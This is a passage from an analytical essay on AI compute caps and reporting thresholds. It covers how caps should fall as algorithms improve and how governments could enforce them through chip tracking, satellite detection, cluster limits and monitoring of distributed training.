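- Society may get better at coping with what such models can do.
- As computing gets cheaper and methods improve, more startups and universities may cross it, which burdens them and the regulator.

The last reason has nothing to do with how dangerous the models are, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator who raises the threshold to save costs accepts more risk. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make a model at the threshold more capable, but also a reason to raise it, because they bring in more developers.

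Raising the threshold in a reporting law is often sensible. The threshold is meant to direct a limited staff to the models most worth examining, which are usually the newest and largest. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP for early 2027 and 235 for 2030. An office that can properly examine 30 models may do better to raise the threshold than to review 235 superficially. If it raises the threshold too far, it will miss some reports, but it can still ask for them later.

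A ban, by contrast, is meant to keep everyone below a certain level of capability, and that level doesn't rise when more developers can reach it. If ten times as many developers can build a dangerous model, the case for forbidding it gets stronger. So someone can consistently want to raise the threshold in California's law and lower the cap in a treaty.

If a cap stopped the largest training runs from growing, regulators would no longer have to raise the reporting threshold to keep up with them. If regulators lowered the cap, they would also have to lower the monitored tier below it, because that tier is meant to reveal whether developers are approaching dangerous capabilities with less compute.

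### Which capability to hold constant

The formula treats capability as one quantity, but methods improve at different speeds for different tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compute needed for a given level of general knowledge falls 3x a year and the compute needed for a given level of hacking skill falls 10x. After two years, a cap tightened at the general-knowledge rate would be about 11 times too high to hold hacking skill at its original level. A cap tightened at the hacking rate would leave developers about one-eleventh of the compute they need to keep the same general knowledge.

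A regulator could tighten the cap in line with the average improvement across many abilities. Heim and Koessler suggest that a standard set of benchmarks could one day make effective compute something like "GDP per capita" for AI. Such an index would be stable and hard to dispute, but it could hide a rapid rise in the one ability that matters. The regulator could instead list the abilities the cap is meant to prevent and tighten it to match whichever is improving fastest. For MIRI, the obvious ability to track is automating AI research. The cap would then be stricter than necessary for everything else, and tests for that ability are among the hardest to design.

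No training cap can prevent gains that come from finding better ways to use existing models. MIRI's technical body would watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better at a critical task. If people find one, lowering the cap can keep developers from training equally good models in future, but people could still use the method on the old model.

Heim and Koessler also question whether a threshold should aim to hold capability constant, since risk depends partly on the world outside the model. If hospitals, banks and software companies become harder to attack, a given level of hacking skill does less damage. The threshold therefore needs to fall at most as fast as algorithms improve, and the right pace may be slower. This argument is weaker for superintelligence, because better defenses would do little against a system that can outthink the people running them.

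## Whether a tighter cap can be enforced

If a cap is cut to a tenth of its level, a developer can exceed it in the same time with a tenth as many chips. As a regulator lowers the cap to hold capability constant, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller sites. Once those sites are too small to find, the cap limits only developers who choose to comply.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure nobody misuses chips that are already monitored, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding undeclared chips. A lower cap makes the first two tasks more expensive, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no particular cap size at which those tasks fail. They conclude that finding undeclared chips becomes impossible first.

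### Watching known chips and counting new ones

At a monitored site, inspectors can install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten think this works at any cap, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and can always fall back on a complete shutdown.

A tighter cap may be harder to enforce because smaller runs use fewer chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as a kind of bookkeeping. The operator records what every chip does, inspectors test the records, and the operator must then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 79% of them, a run of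 10^25 takes 8%, and a run of 10^24 takes 0.8%.

With a cap of 10^24, the records would thus have to account for more than 99% of the site's work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises a similar problem worldwide, since a small enough share of all AI compute could fall within the checks' margin of error.

Scher and Thiergart add that most of the technical methods need years of development. Rerunning work, for example, requires a data centre that both rival governments trust with their secrets. Until the methods are ready, governments would have to give foreign inspectors much more access or switch chips off. Switching chips off would deprive people of the existing models that most proposals let them keep.

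New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors can count chips as they leave the factories, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. Such a factory would become more feasible if simpler chips were enough to break the cap, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied. If governments track every new chip, they have to search only for chips made before the agreement.

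### Finding undeclared chips

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located sites holding only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. Governments could probably do better, because they can require owners to report their chips and sellers to hand over their records.

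Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese buyers. The rest belong to smaller cloud companies, research laboratories, other businesses and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

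A million H100s working together at 40% utilisation could perform 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. This is a rough upper bound on hidden capacity, and there is no evidence that anyone has gathered so many undeclared chips.

Satellite images can reveal large sites, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a building with 100 chips shows nothing distinctive from the outside.

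Electricity records can narrow the search, but inspectors would still have to go inside the buildings, because many ordinary businesses also use a lot of power around the clock. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and in 2024 more than 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI, according to Scher and Thiergart.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The study also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

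### Which caps a hidden site could break

The table shows roughly how long a site of each size would need to reach each cap at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Visible from outside | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to miss | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Usually | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
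| 1,000 | Doubtful | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | Hardly | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 16 | No | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |

A site with just under 10,000 H100s, which satellites might miss, could perform almost 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. It would need about eight years to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP, so satellite monitoring would protect that cap well. The same site could break a cap of 10^26 in about ten months and one of 10^25 in a month. To enforce those lower caps, governments would have to rely much more on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

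Tightening would soon bring a high cap down to that range. If a cap starts at 10^27 and falls 3x a year to match progress in methods, it drops below 1.3 × 10^26 in 23 months, or in 11 months if it falls 10x a year.

Better hardware shortens these times. Satellites detect the cooling a site needs, and chips do more work per watt each year, so a site can do more computation with the same cooling. Scher and Thiergart estimate this gain at about 1.6x a year. If the cap also falls 3x a year, the margin shrinks 4.8x a year and lasts about 16 months.

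The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers could halve every time in it, for example from five years to two and a half at 40% utilisation. MIRI's figure of 730 days for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP matches the time they would take at full 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues get the same figure by assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic.

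### The 16-chip limit

MIRI wants every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored site because smaller clusters would take a very long time to exceed its cap. A 730-day training run would be unprecedented, and inspectors might notice it before it finished. But MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters of this size.

Scher and colleagues plan to find the largest clusters first. Authorities would register those above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The treaty text is stricter and requires countries to find all clusters within 120 days.

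Each deadline in the plan falls just before the smallest cluster in its group could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP. At Scher and colleagues' assumed speed, 1,000 chips would need 11.7 days, and 100 chips would need 117 days. But larger clusters in the same group are faster. A cluster of 9,000 chips could finish in 1.3 days, while the plan gives authorities until day 10 to register it. If the cap were 10^23 FLOP, even the smallest clusters could finish well before their deadlines.

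To keep 730 days of protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall in proportion to the cap. It would reach a single chip after two and a half years if the cap fell by a factor of 3 each year, and after 14 months if it fell by a factor of 10. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall, for instance to eight chips.

### Training spread over many sites

So far, the calculations have assumed that each run takes place at one site. Developers prefer this because the chips have to exchange a lot of data during training. But researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, known as distributed training. If several sites can share a run, their combined speed determines how long it takes:

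time = cap / (number of sites × chips per site × speed per chip × efficiency)

Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips divided among 20 sites, each drawing about 6 megawatts. At 40% utilisation, one site would take 16 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. All 20 together would take ten months with no loss of speed, or 19 months at 50% efficiency, meaning that slower connections between sites halved their speed. A satellite search that can detect only sites above 10 megawatts might miss all 20.

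*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that sites below the registration limit could together exceed a cap, and recommends a chip registry, a memory limit, whistleblower programmes and inspections at short notice. Scher and colleagues already include a memory limit, since they require monitoring of any cluster that exceeds either the speed or the memory of 16 H100s.

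Barnett suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters if a memory limit is not enough, although this would make monitoring more intrusive. Intelligence agencies could also search for distributed runs. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but he warns that capable developers might evade such checks.

Distributed training makes it harder to find a forbidden run by looking for large buildings, but this matters less if inspectors count chips. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than data centres. Scher and colleagues also expect whistleblowers to be very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size down to 16 chips. They expect satellites to be that useful only for clusters of 10,000 chips or more.

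Some critics doubt that a tighter cap can be enforced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The paper also warns that if distributed training keeps improving, outsiders could lose the ability within a decade to detect frontier training runs by physical means. Governments could still track chips, but they would have to start before too many had spread beyond their reach.

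### How compute limits could stop working

Barnett argues that continued algorithmic progress would eventually make compute limits unworkable even if governments kept lowering the cap. As methods improve, training a dangerous model takes fewer chips, until it can be done on a cluster too small to monitor. In his extreme case, someone could train one on a single consumer graphics card.

As a rough calculation, suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. One H100, which is faster than a consumer card, performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, or about 80,000 times less. Better methods would close that gap in about 5 years if they cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 each year, 10 years at a factor of 3, and 16 years at a factor of 2.

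The slower rates are more plausible for such small runs, since Forethought estimates about 1.9x a year at a constant, very small amount of compute. But a cap could become unenforceable long before one chip was enough, because governments would have to find clusters of 1,000 chips, and later clusters of 100.

Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Recovering chips that have spread widely would be difficult but might be possible. Governments could more easily fix weak monitoring or admit inspectors they had earlier refused.

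### What could keep a cap enforceable

Monitoring chip production would keep new chips out of undeclared sites. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so the stock already hidden at those sites would shrink as chips wore out or became obsolete. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, the stock would have to shrink by two-thirds a year to keep its capacity for training dangerous models from growing.

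The concentrated supply chain makes this monitoring practical, and Barnett wants export controls on chip-making equipment to keep it concentrated. But China is already building its own supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to Nvidia's suppliers. Monitoring AI chips would also not cover the consumer cards in Barnett's example, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

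Governments could also move scattered chips into monitored centres. Scher and colleagues propose leaving large data centres where they are and relocating clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do, and governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to watch, but governments would have to find the chips first.

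Barnett suggests that governments start now by limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent computing power instead. New chips could also report their own location. Scher and colleagues expect that it will take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that can withstand capable governments, and more time to build or retrofit the chips.

Restricting research would slow the fall in the number of chips needed. If methods improved 2x a year instead of 10x, the 16-chip limit would fall to one chip in four years instead of 14 months. Barnett supports all three measures. They could keep a cap enforceable for much longer, but unless progress stops, the compute needed for a dangerous model will keep falling.

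### Signs that a cap is failing

One of the earliest signs of forbidden research would be better models from legal training runs, which the tests in MIRI's agreement are meant to detect. Finding an unapproved technique in a monitored run would be direct evidence.

An overseer could use the test results to recalculate how long the largest unmonitored cluster would need to train a model as capable as the cap originally allowed. Suppose this takes 730 days when the agreement begins. If training methods become three times as efficient, it would take only 243 days, and the overseer would know that the cluster limit was too loose, even if nobody had broken the rules.

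Inconsistencies in chip records would be another warning sign. Scher and colleagues would require an updated register every 90 days, notice of every transfer and a certificate for every chip destroyed. Inspectors could compare the register with factory output, but even small discrepancies would matter. A site with 10,000 chips would hold only 0.05% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's estimate, so an inventory that was 99.9% complete could still omit two such sites.

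The records also need a common unit. Epoch AI bases H100-equivalents on 8-bit speed where a chip supports it, while Scher and colleagues start from 16-bit speed, so their totals for the same chips can differ.

Inspectors should also worry if a government stops admitting them, puts more AI chips in military sites or recruits leading researchers for work it won't explain. None of these proves a violation. But Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

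The clearest sign of a violation would be a model more capable than any legal training run could produce, but by then someone would already have trained it. An overseer that waits for proof may act too late, so it should respond when legal models improve or chip records become inconsistent.
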